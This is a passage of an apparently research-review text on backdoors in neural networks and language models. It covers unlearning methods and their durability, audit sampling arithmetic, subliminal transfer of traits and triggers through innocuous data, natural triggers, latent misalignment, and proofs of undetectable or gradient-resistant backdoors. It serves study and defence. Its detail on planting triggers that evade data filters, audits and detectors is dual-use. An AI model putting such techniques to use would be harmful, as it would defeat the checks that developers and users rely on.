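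PAM did less well when Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested it on ten attacks in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. Retraining brought the backdoors back to an average success rate of 45 per cent. Even for the simplest attack, a small patch on the image, the success rate after retraining was at most 4 per cent in the 2024 study but 58 per cent in the 2026 study. Both studies used the same image collection and type of network, so PAM's durability must depend on other details of the set-up.

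Zhu and colleagues' own method, BI-BAU, alters clean images to move the model's internal features towards those of the backdoor, then trains the model to label the altered images correctly. With the better of its two versions, the ten attacks succeeded 4 per cent of the time on average, rising to 12 per cent after retraining. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 90 to 84 per cent.

They also retested training on the true trigger. The average after retraining was 10 per cent, but nearly all of that came from two attacks, at 71 and 26 per cent. Knowing the trigger does not guarantee durable removal either, unless those two backdoors are so easy to learn that a clean model would have learned them just as fast.

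### A stricter test of erasure

Taken together, these experiments suggest four conditions that a method should meet before anyone says that it erases backdoors:

- The attack success rate is no higher than in a comparable clean model.
- Retraining on a few triggered examples restores the backdoor no faster than it would plant it in that clean model.
- The weights and activations contain no trace of the backdoor that the clean model lacks.
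- All this also holds for triggers and behaviours on which nobody tuned the method.

The retraining test needs a clean model for comparison, especially with language models. Souly and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a new backdoor with fewer than 100 poisoned examples, so retraining a treated model on 100 such examples could create the backdoor again even if the treatment had erased it.

Many methods meet the first condition at least approximately. NEEDLE meets it for most backdoors with a known trigger, the dummy method when the defender has guessed the behaviour, and OrthoPurify in models that handle images. Pruning, CROW and BEEAR meet it only for some backdoors or by badly degrading the model.

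The evidence on relearning comes mainly from image classifiers. BI-BAU comes close to the standard set by training on the true trigger, while PAM met it in 2024 but not in 2026. Iwahana and colleagues did not try to restore the backdoors that their dummy method disabled. The main experiments on NEEDLE and the Qwen3-8B agents did not include this test either.

No method has clearly met the condition on internal traces. OrthoPurify removes most of the one trace its designers measured, but the treated Qwen3-8B agent still showed remnants. Finding a trace shows that erasure failed, but auditors can only look for known kinds of trace, so finding none doesn't show that it succeeded.

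The evidence is most mixed for unfamiliar backdoors. OrthoPurify handled six attacks with the same main settings, while BI-BAU had uneven results on ten. Installing and then unlearning a second backdoor often worked on the Qwen3-8B agents, even though its trigger and action differed from the original's. However, the dummy method largely failed once the behaviour changed.

An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't check the first two conditions on their own model. They have to rely on how the method performed on backdoors that researchers planted, and hope the hidden one is similar. Some theoretical work avoids this problem by proving that a procedure removes certain backdoors without detecting them, but the proofs cover only restricted kinds of tasks.

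## Can a model trained on audited data still have a hidden trigger?

A model trained on audited data can still have a hidden trigger. An audit can catch planted documents, but a model can also learn a trigger from data that look harmless, and ordinary data can give it triggers that nobody planted. The guarantee an audit can support depends on what "clean" means.

### Three meanings of clean data

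People use "clean data" in at least three senses:

- Clean content: no document looks malicious.
- Clean origin: no document came from an attacker.
- Clean influence: no document pushes the model towards unwanted behaviour.

An audit can check content in the documents somebody reads, for the kinds of attack the reader knows about. Checking origin is harder because the text of a web page doesn't show who wrote it or last changed it. The auditor needs records of where each document came from, and these are usually sparse for text gathered from the open web. Nobody can establish a document's influence on the model by reading the data alone, because that influence also depends on the model and the training procedure.

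Data can be clean in content but not in origin, or the reverse. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a large image collection and left the labels unchanged. The pictures looked plausible and every label was correct, but adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the trained classifier towards "cat". This dataset could pass a check of its content, although an attacker had made part of it. A hostile forum post by an ordinary user could fail the same check, although no attacker planted it.

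An attack is possible even when the author of every training example is known. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a technique that selects existing training examples by how closely they agree with a biased model. The selection could then pass on the bias even if every example had an innocent author. An audit of the data's origin therefore has to cover who chose the documents as well as who wrote them.

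### How much an auditor has to read

Suppose a corpus contains 250 poisoned documents, as many as it took to plant the gibberish backdoor in models of every tested size. An auditor reads a random share *f* of the corpus. The chance of missing any one poisoned document is 1 − *f*, so

chance of meeting at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^250

Reading 0.1 per cent of the corpus gives a 22 per cent chance, and reading 1 per cent gives a 92 per cent chance.

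Although this formula does not include the size of the corpus, that size determines how long an audit takes. The largest model in that experiment trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the poisoned documents averaged about 1,700 tokens each. If the other documents were equally long, the corpus held about 155 million documents. Reading 1 per cent of them at one minute each would take one person about 26,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work.

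Recognising a poisoned document is the harder part. If the auditor recognises only a share *r* of the poisoned documents they read, *f* in the formula becomes *f* × *r*. An auditor who recognises one in ten must read 1 per cent of the corpus to have the same 22 per cent chance as a perfect reader who reads 0.1 per cent. If the poisoned documents look like all the others, *r* is close to zero and reading more hardly helps.

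For the German-switching model, the poison might be 250 English pages that mention "larkspur" and then continue in German. Any one of them could pass for an ordinary bilingual gardening page. The pattern is visible only when several of the pages are compared, and an auditor reading 1 per cent of the corpus would see two or three of them among 1.5 million others.

A program can read the whole corpus and compare documents with each other, which makes a repeated trigger word much easier to find. At an error rate of 1 per cent, it would also wrongly flag about 1.5 million harmless documents, which somebody must read or delete unread. Deleting them may be acceptable, but the program still finds only the patterns its designers thought to look for.

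### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output, even though the output is unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to give a teacher a preference for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Teachers trained to behave in broadly harmful ways also passed that behaviour on through numbers.

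The effect usually requires that teacher and student come from the same base model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters and then had it answer unrelated questions. After training on those answers, a student from the same base model counted letters with 44 per cent accuracy, up from 27 per cent. A student from a different family, Nemotron, stayed just under 10 per cent.

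This condition fits the explanation in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). The numbers have no meaning in themselves, but the teacher and student share the same arbitrary associations between numbers and everything else they have learned. A preference slightly skews the teacher's numbers, and learning to reproduce that skew moves the student towards the same preference. No human reader can see this pattern, so an auditor has to use the model itself to look for it.

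*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces much of the effect to a single direction in the teacher's activations. When the researchers removed this direction while the teacher wrote the student's training data, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the direction to a model with no special system prompt, the data it wrote passed on the trait.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether the effect also works through ordinary prose with a fixed meaning. Teacher models with a preference for one animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the team kept only the most faithful ones and removed any that contained words related to the animal. Compared with training on a neutral teacher's paraphrases, training on the remaining ones raised the student's preference by 19 percentage points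 for dolphins, 11 for eagles, and only 2 to 3 for elephants and wolves. The result for owls was not statistically significant.

When teachers that favoured dolphins paraphrased sentences criticising the animals, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies, the students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. In a sample checked by another model, fewer than 0.5 per cent of the paraphrases softened or reversed the criticism. No people checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so subtle differences may remain. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated them, which could help when checking the content fails.

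### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds a trained correction to each frozen weight matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

The rank *r* limits how many independent directions the correction *BA* can use, and α scales its size. In a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. Transfer weakened at higher ranks for all four, and no preference transferred when the team trained all the weights.

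Later work supports part of this claim. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that tuning the learning rate separately for each rank removes the peak at middle ranks. Transfer then falls steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. As before, training all the weights produced no transfer, at least with the roughly 26,000 examples used.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found a more persistent effect with 100,000 number sequences. Training multiplied the probability of the trait-matching answer by an average of about 48 at rank 8 and about 31 at rank 256. Students with all weights trainable still produced cats more often than the original model did. The two studies used different models and measures, so the amount of data may not fully explain the difference.

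Low rank clearly strengthens subliminal learning, but calling the whole effect an artefact of LoRA is an overstatement. Even if it were one, the many developers who fine-tune with LoRA would still be at risk. A developer who trains all the weights on a modest amount of data faces less risk. All of these experiments involved fine-tuning existing language models, so they don't show how strong the effect would be in pretraining.

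### Whether a trigger can pass on in this way

The original owl experiment, the paraphrase study and most later work transmitted general traits, which appear without any trigger. Dubiński and colleagues transmitted a triggered behaviour. Their teacher, a model with 9 billion weights, answered in French about 95 per cent of the time when a prompt contained a female name, and never otherwise. They trained students from the same base model on about 90,000 of the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French.

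The students answered in French on an average of 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names across three runs, which ranged from 15 to 39 per cent. They never did so when the prompt had a male name or no name. They also answered in French on 20 per cent of prompts with female names that the teacher had not trained on.

This could not happen in the three-weight model, where training on clean inputs never changes w₃. A deep network uses many of the same weights for numbers and for names, so training on one can alter its response to the other.

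In the main experiment, the students learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next token, as well as from the text. Developers do use this method when they train one model to imitate another. A student trained only on the numbers themselves, from a different teacher with the same rule, needed 4.5 million sequences. It answered in French on at most 17 per cent of prompts with female names, and on 8.5 per cent at the end of training. The main experiment also restricted which weights LoRA could change, which strengthened the transfer and is not standard practice. The result proves that a trigger can pass through data with harmless content, but it gives little idea of how often this would happen in ordinary development.

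*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) found that filters that caught every example of a standard planted trigger failed against a subtler kind of poisoning. This poisoning worked between different base models and could also pass on a triggered behaviour.

A general trait can also become tied to a trigger by accident. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The best student named wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers with that system prompt, 0.9 per cent with Qwen's usual one, and 13 per cent with an empty one. The teacher had no such trigger. The student had tied the preference to words present throughout its training, so a tester using a different system prompt could easily have missed it.

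### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

Data attribution tries to measure influence directly. It estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour, whatever the example seems to be about. A common estimate is

influence of example z on behaviour q ≈ G_z · H⁻¹G_q

Here G_z is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and G_q is the gradient of the loss on examples of the behaviour. The matrix H describes how gradients change as the weights change. Without H, the formula is the same kind of inner product that predicts whether a clean training step weakens a backdoor.

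*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three attribution methods on three models with 1 to 7 billion weights, using three animal preferences in each. For a preference for dogs in the 3-billion-weight model, training on the 30 per cent of examples that the best method ranked highest reproduced the full effect, and training only on low-ranked examples removed it. The ranking was much less useful for elephants in the same model. In the largest model, no method reliably ranked whole examples for any animal except dogs.

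Masking individual tokens worked better than dropping whole examples, probably because only a few tokens in each example carry the signal. The most effective token-level method compared the outputs of teacher models with different favourite animals and masked the tokens where the outputs differed. An auditor facing an unknown attacker doesn't have a set of teacher models like this to compare.

Attribution is also limited for backdoors because the auditor must specify the behaviour before computing G_q. Weckbecker and colleagues could do this because they knew which animal to ask about. For the German-switching model, the right query is an English question that contains "larkspur", paired with a German answer. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't write that query, and a query without that word would tend to pick out German text in general. Attribution may help to find the source of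 a known backdoor, but it can't certify that a dataset is free of all unwanted influence.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Normally trained models can have triggers too. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 models downloaded from the internet and found 315 of what they call natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Most of the models were image classifiers. One assigned about 94 per cent of 50,000 test images to a single class when a patch covering less than 1 per cent of the picture was added. In a model that judged whether film reviews were positive, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90 per cent of test samples from positive to negative.

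Tao and colleagues counted a trigger as a backdoor if the model was accurate on ordinary inputs, the same transformation sent most inputs of a class to a chosen wrong class, and a person looking at the changed input still assigned it to its original class. They deliberately did not require that anyone had intended the trigger.

They attribute these triggers mainly to the composition of the datasets, and less to the models' design and training. An auditor could look for lopsided associations in a labelled dataset by counting how often each word appears with each label, but a simple count would miss more complicated patterns.

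Later work found natural triggers in language models for code, but they were weaker in models that generate text. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for variable and function names that changed a model's output. They fine-tuned UniXcoder to detect defects, and one trigger changed its verdict on 73.8 per cent of samples. They also tested StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, which have roughly a billion weights each, with triggers meant to reverse a word in a summary of the code, such as "open" to "close". These worked on average 5 per cent of the time in StarCoder and 7 per cent in DeepSeek-Coder. Backdoors planted in the defect detectors for comparison worked almost every time.

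The output of a two-class classifier is much easier to control than that of a model that writes whole sentences, so these figures don't show that language models in general resist natural triggers. Both text-generating models were also small. Neither study found a natural trigger for anything as elaborate as the coding agents' command to send out a credentials file.

In chatbots, the closest parallel comes from attempts to repair bad behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on many other subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies, including mixing in harmless data and training the model afterwards on good answers. The models behaved well on standard tests but could still misbehave when the context resembled the original bad data. The paper calls this remaining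 misalignment "latent" and "backdoor-like". Nobody had chosen the trigger, but the training data contained bad examples, so checking the data might have given a warning.

### Should a natural trigger count as a backdoor?

The definition of a backdoor doesn't depend on who put it there. If a model fails on the word "tomatoes", the failure is the same for the user whether an attacker or a lopsided collection of reviews caused it. This is a good reason to include natural triggers in any promise that a model has no hidden triggers.

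The cause of a trigger matters for a promise that nobody tampered with the model. An attacker who plants a trigger chooses both the trigger and the behaviour in advance, while one who relies on a natural trigger has to search for it and accept whatever behaviour it produces. Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers can carry over between models fine-tuned on the same data, so the search does not always require access to the target model.

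"Backdoor" becomes a doubtful label when a search algorithm assembles a trigger that has little to do with the training data. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the made-up name "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" led a model to call defective code safe. The word "Choice" did not occur in the dataset they used for that task. The model may be sensitive to strange inputs, as many networks are, without having learned a rule about this one. Khaddaj and colleagues give a different borderline case, a classifier that answers "tennis ball" when somebody adds a tennis ball to a picture of something else. The answer isn't clearly wrong, since the picture now contains a tennis ball.

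Examining a model's internals may also fail to show whether a trigger was planted. The planted trigger that Lasnier and colleagues studied used some of the same components that the models ordinarily use to choose a language. But in Chen and colleagues' comparison, inputs with a planted trigger formed separate clusters in the deeper layers of a small code model, while inputs with natural triggers stayed mixed with ordinary ones. A test that looks for such clusters might catch planted triggers and miss natural ones.

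Khaddaj and colleagues conclude more generally that, without some assumption about the data or the attack, no method can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. Some filters assume that poisoned examples form a separate group inside the model. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples reduces accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows which assumption a filter makes can try to design an attack that violates it.

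They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average score on examples with a feature when exactly *k* training examples contain that feature. The feature's strength is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature is strong if one more example of it changes the trained model a lot. If a natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, the method flags the natural one, but that feature would also have made a more effective backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues illustrated the measure on a small image collection by training 100,000 classifiers on random halves of the data. Their practical detector uses an approximation that needs less computation, but applying the idea to the pretraining data of a large language model would be a much larger task.

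### When filtering the data is enough

Manoj and Blum give the best theoretical case for auditing. They get a stronger result from a stronger assumption, that the learner knows the full set of triggers an attacker might use, though not which one the attacker chose. Under this and some further conditions, filtering out the poison and learning a model that resists every trigger in the set are nearly the same problem, so anyone who can do one can do the other.

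The result uses an adversarial loss, which measures how easily the possible triggers can fool a classifier *h*:

adversarial loss of h on S = share of examples (x, y) in S for which some allowed trigger τ makes h(τ(x)) ≠ y

Leaving the input unchanged also counts as an allowed trigger, so ordinary mistakes are included.

Suppose an attacker adds to a spam filter's training data some spam emails that contain a special character and are labeled "not spam". If the filter learns this rule, the character can disguise any other spam email, so the adversarial loss on clean spam is high. If the filter ignores the character, it gets the poisoned examples wrong. Because no filter can do well on both the clean and the poisoned spam, a high adversarial loss after training signals that the dataset may be poisoned, and a low one means that the filter already resists the triggers. Manoj and Blum prove that,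 with enough data, the learner can with high probability either obtain a resistant classifier or reject the dataset as corrupted. In a small test on handwritten digits, the adversarial training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples.

In one direction of the equivalence, a successful audit makes it possible to train a classifier that resists the triggers even on new data. The result assumes that poisoned examples make up at most a third of the data. The audit must keep nearly all the clean examples and remove enough poison that some classifier has a low adversarial loss on what remains. Training for low adversarial loss then produces this resistant classifier.

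In the other direction, a learner that resists triggers despite poisoned data can be used to filter out the poison. It gives a poisoned example its true label, which contradicts the label the attacker planted. Suppose 10,000 examples include 300 poisoned ones, the two classes are equally common, and the learner's classifier has an adversarial loss of 1 per cent. Its predictions will differ from the labels of at least about 294 of the poisoned examples and at most about 97 of the 9,700 clean ones. Deleting every example where the two differ therefore removes almost all the poison and few clean examples. The theorem covers datasets with up to a sixth of their examples poisoned, and requires a learner that can tolerate twice the share of poisoned examples actually present.

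In this setting, filtering is both sufficient and unavoidable, because any method that learns safely from poisoned data could also serve as a filter. The protection extends to natural triggers if they are in the known set. But it depends on training for low adversarial loss after the audit. Ordinary training on the filtered data doesn't guarantee this protection, as the natural backdoors in normally trained classifiers illustrate.

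The equivalence is about how much data each task needs. It extends to computing time only when the learner can minimise the adversarial loss efficiently, which is possible for some linear classifiers but may be infeasible in other cases.

Language models do not fit these assumptions. Nobody can list every word, style or circumstance that might serve as a trigger, and most prompts have many acceptable answers instead of one true label. The number sequences that taught a model to answer women's names in French did not contradict any correct label, so a filter that looks for such contradictions would have found nothing to delete. Even a perfect filter would not stop a backdoor inserted by means other than the data, such as the randomness used in training or a later edit to the weights.

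## Can a backdoor be impossible to find or remove even in principle?

Some backdoors are impossible to find with realistic computing power if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proofs cover attackers who can edit a model directly or choose the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can only add labelled examples to the training data has no comparable guarantee that the backdoor will stay hidden. Removal is more feasible than detection for at least some simple tasks, because a user can get correct answers from a backdoored model without finding the backdoor, but nobody has extended that result to language.

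### What "undetectable" means

The usual definition comes from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Suppose a firm either trains a classifier honestly or uses a second procedure, which returns a backdoored classifier and a secret key. With the key, the firm can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives a different answer. An auditor receives one classifier and has to decide which procedure produced it. The auditor's test has an advantage of

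advantage = | P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model) |

A test's advantage is the difference between the share of backdoored models it flags and the share of clean models it flags, so a test that flags 60 per cent of each has an advantage of zero. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has an advantage that is close to zero and shrinks further as the key or the network grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

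Black-box undetectability applies to auditors who can only query the model, while white-box undetectability is much stronger because it also applies to auditors who can read every weight. Both cover tests that nobody has invented yet, but they rest on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. Neither covers an auditor with unlimited time, who could try every possible key.

### A trigger condition that works like a signature

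In a digital signature scheme, only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any classifier has a backdoored version that is triggered only when one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on them.

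Without the secret key, no efficient search can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This makes the backdoor black-box undetectable, so testing more prompts or choosing them more cleverly won't expose it. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help create new ones either, because old signatures don't let anyone forge a new one. By contrast, anyone who sees "larkspur" trigger the German-switching model can reuse the word.

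Reading the weights doesn't help an auditor produce a trigger, but it may reveal that the network contains a signature check, since the proof doesn't show that the check is hidden. The auditor would then know that the backdoor exists and what condition triggers it, but still couldn't activate it.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

Suppose a bank hires a firm to train a loan classifier. The bank specifies the data and the algorithm, and demands proof that the firm used both as agreed. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for one class of models, this proof does not rule out a hidden backdoor.

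The models use random Fourier features. Their first layer has random weights that training never changes, and each unit in it applies a cosine. Training adjusts only how the units' outputs are combined. A dishonest firm can replace the random weights with ones that look random but contain a hidden pattern, and do the rest of the training honestly. Anyone who knows the pattern can then change the classifier's answer on any input by slightly adjusting that input.

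This backdoor is white-box undetectable. An auditor who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training still can't efficiently tell the model from one trained without a backdoor, unless some problems about geometric lattices are easier to solve than cryptographers think. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. The 2022 paper gives a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs), under a different assumption.

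The hidden pattern is less well protected than a signature key because the trigger adds the same change to every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can copy that change. The models are also much simpler than modern networks, in which training alters the random starting weights, so the result doesn't show that somebody could hide a backdoor in a large language model by controlling its random numbers.

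The bank could close this gap by supplying the random numbers itself, or by having several parties generate them jointly so that no single party controls the result. Proving that it followed the agreed procedure would take the firm considerably more work than the training itself. The proof would also help only a bank that knows exactly what training it wants, because a bank that relies on the firm to design the training has nothing to check the firm's work against.

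### Surviving gradient descent

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that anyone can rewrite any network so that gradient descent never changes its weights, because the gradient is zero for every loss. The new network computes exactly the same function, has a similar size and is one layer deeper.

In the three-weight model, clean training changed every weight except w₃, but in the rewritten network, no weight receives a gradient from any example. Even training on triggered inputs with the correct answers, which completely removed the speech backdoors, would not change the network.

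The proof relies on redundancy. The rewritten network can tolerate a change to any single weight, just as a message that repeats its contents can survive one misprint. Such a change leaves the loss the same, so the gradient is zero everywhere.

An owner who tried to fine-tune such a network would soon notice that it learned nothing. The theorem doesn't cover treatments that change many weights without following a gradient, such as pruning. Someone reading the weights could also see the redundancy. The 2022 paper left open whether its white-box undetectable backdoors could also be made to survive gradient descent.

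### Obfuscated networks

The white-box result for random features covers very few models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to any training method, as long as the developer obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. A company might obfuscate a network to protect its intellectual property or private training data.

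The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of similar size behave identically, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Under these assumptions, an auditor can't distinguish an obfuscated clean network from an obfuscated backdoored one, and seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

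Kalavasis and colleagues need an extra assumption for language models, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a number can. They assume a steganographic function, a method for hiding a message in ordinary-looking text.

They describe these constructions as purely theoretical, and indistinguishability obfuscation remains impractical. The theorem also compares two obfuscated networks, so it does not cover a buyer who refuses to accept an obfuscated network.

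### Pretrained image classifiers

We can say that a backdoored model looks like a clean one only if we specify what clean models look like. This is easy for random features, because an honest developer draws the weights from a known distribution. It is harder for ordinary pretrained networks, because nobody can write down the distribution of weights that honest training of a deep network produces.

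*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by constructing its own set of clean models, which are copies of one honestly trained classifier with a little random noise added to some of the weights. The original classifier's top class must usually score clearly above the others, and the noise must be too small to close the gap. The copies then assign the same class as the original to almost every input, so a fair detector has to accept them as clean. A backdoored model counts as undetectable if every efficient test's advantage over random guessing in telling it from these noisy copies tends to zero as the layers become wider.

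The "Sparse Backdoor" meets this definition if sparse PCA detection is hard. The problem is to decide whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. The backdoored model's weights contain the same noise as the clean copies, plus a faint pattern of this kind. In the proof, having the original classifier's weights doesn't help the detector, because the noise still masks the pattern.

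The guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures. The hardness assumption implies that a detector's advantage tends to zero but doesn't specify how quickly, so it doesn't bound the advantage for a network of a particular size.

Choudhary and colleagues tested the backdoor in three types of image classifier on three datasets. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. One reached 0.50 in two of the nine combinations of classifier and dataset, though each figure comes from only ten pairs of models.

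An accuracy test might do better in some cases. In the ResNet-18 network, the noisy clean copies classified 86.8 per cent of images in a standard collection correctly, while the backdoored versions averaged 78.3 per cent. A detector given the expected accuracy could often separate the two. In a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the difference was only 0.2 percentage points. The theorem describes what happens as a network's layers grow ever wider, so it doesn't rule out a visible gap in a network of fixed size.

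Although the backdoor was hard to detect, it wasn't always hard to remove. The team fine-tuned the final layers on a few hundred clean images for 20 passes. On one dataset, the attack success rate stayed above 99 per cent in two of the three networks. On another dataset, the rate fell from 80 to 3 per cent in ResNet-18.

The construction needs a classifier that ends in fully connected layers. It is an open question whether the construction would work for language, because that depends on finding an input that sends a strong enough signal into those layers.

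### Catching the trigger as it arrives

An operator doesn't necessarily need to know whether a model has a backdoor. It may be enough to recognise a triggered input when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function *f* that sorts them into two classes.
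2. Chance picks one input from that distribution, *x\**, to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** that gives a different answer from *f* on *x\**, but differs from it on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with *x\**, and has to decide which.

Both functions must come from a known class, such as all the functions a particular network can compute. The share ε limits how often the backdoor can be active, so it acts as the trigger frequency.

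The defender has a chance because the trigger is chosen at random. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others. If the attacker knew *x\** from the start, they could choose an *f* that outputs 1 on *x\** and an *f\** that outputs 1 on some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, together with another input on which it almost certainly outputs 0, so they could only guess whether the function had a backdoor.

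The game is easier for the defender than a real attack because its trigger is random, while real attackers choose their own. Christiano and colleagues were also interested in models that learn, without any attacker, to misbehave outside training, where nothing makes the trigger random either.

### VC dimension and the frequency of the trigger

With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each function labels points in a plane according to which side of a straight line they fall on. Three points that don't lie on a line can receive all eight possible labellings, but no set of four points can receive all sixteen, so the VC dimension is 3. Unlike memorisation capacity, the VC dimension doesn't depend on whether the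 functions still solve the original task.

Christiano and colleagues proved that if the VC dimension is *d*, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(d × ε) )

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can be almost certain of winning only if ε is far smaller than 1/*d*.

The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and compares the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. The sample has to be small enough that it probably misses the inputs on which the attacker changed the answer, but large enough to learn from, since a good learner's error rate after *m* examples is at most about *d*/*m*. The defender repeats the process with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

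Suppose *d* is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. With 200,000 examples per round, each round has at most a 20 per cent chance of including a changed answer, and the learner's own error rate is at most 0.5 per cent. After enough rounds, the defender wins at least about 98.5 per cent of the time.

This fails if ε is as large as 1/*d*. Roughly speaking, the attacker can use *d* equally likely inputs that the class can label in any way, and change the label of one. The other labels contain no information about what that label should have been.

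VC dimension also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function. Christiano and colleagues conclude that, without computational limits, defence is "exactly as hard as learning".

The guarantee is close to useless for a network with billions of weights. Kaneko notes that a network's VC dimension can grow as a power of the number of weights, and that the resulting bounds are loose for large language models. Suppose a network with 8 billion weights has a VC dimension of 8 billion. With the constants in the proof, winning 99 per cent of the time would require about 2.4 trillion examples per round, and the trigger could appear in no more than one input in 12 trillion. The guarantee would therefore not cover a trigger word that occurs in one question in a million. The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time.

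Some large networks may still be defensible against common triggers. The theorem lets the attacker pick the worst function and inputs for the defender, and a trained network may be much simpler than most of the functions it could represent. The game also has only two possible answers, whereas a language model has endlessly many.

### When the defender's computing power is limited

If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient defence exists for that class. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence works for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, again assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. The attacker can change the answer on a single input, and a defender who has the full circuit and that input can do barely better than guessing. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient method can protect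 every function they could compute.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuit in their proof, though a trained network might be hard to understand in a looser sense. They also point out that a defender who had the secret used to build the original function could easily spot the trigger. Knowing how a model was made can therefore make an otherwise infeasible problem easy.

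For some classes of model, defending against a backdoor takes much less computation than learning. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, ending at a leaf that gives the answer. If inputs are random strings of yes and no, a leaf 30 questions deep receives about one input in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, an ordinary input therefore reaches a leaf that deep less than once in a million times. A backdoor that rarely shows on ordinary inputs has to use a deep leaf, so the defender only has to run the tree once on an input and check the depth of the leaf it reaches.

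This defence looks at how the tree reached its answer instead of relearning the function. Nobody has a comparable proof for neural networks. One obvious version of the defence fails even for simple logical formulas, because an attacker can write the formula so that no single part receives an unusual combination of inputs when the trigger is present.

### Why poisoned labels can't hide a trigger condition

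The impossibility results all assume that the attacker has more control than someone who plants documents on the web. Kaneko proved in October 2026 that an attacker who can only poison labels can't get this kind of cryptographic protection.

Let *V* again be the trigger condition, equal to 1 for triggered inputs. The attacker has *m* examples, each labelled with its value of *V*, and trains a model to show the backdoor behaviour on those labelled 1. Suppose the attack works, so that the model misses at most a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and misfires on at most a share ε₀ of the others. Now define

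h(x) = 1 if the trained model shows the backdoor behaviour on x, and 0 otherwise.

This *h* is a classifier for *V* with an error rate of at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁. The attacker obtained it from only *m* labelled examples, so the attacker's training procedure is a method for learning *V*. A defender with *m* labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and expect an equally good classifier. Therefore, if no efficient method can learn *V* from examples, no efficient poisoning attack can install it.

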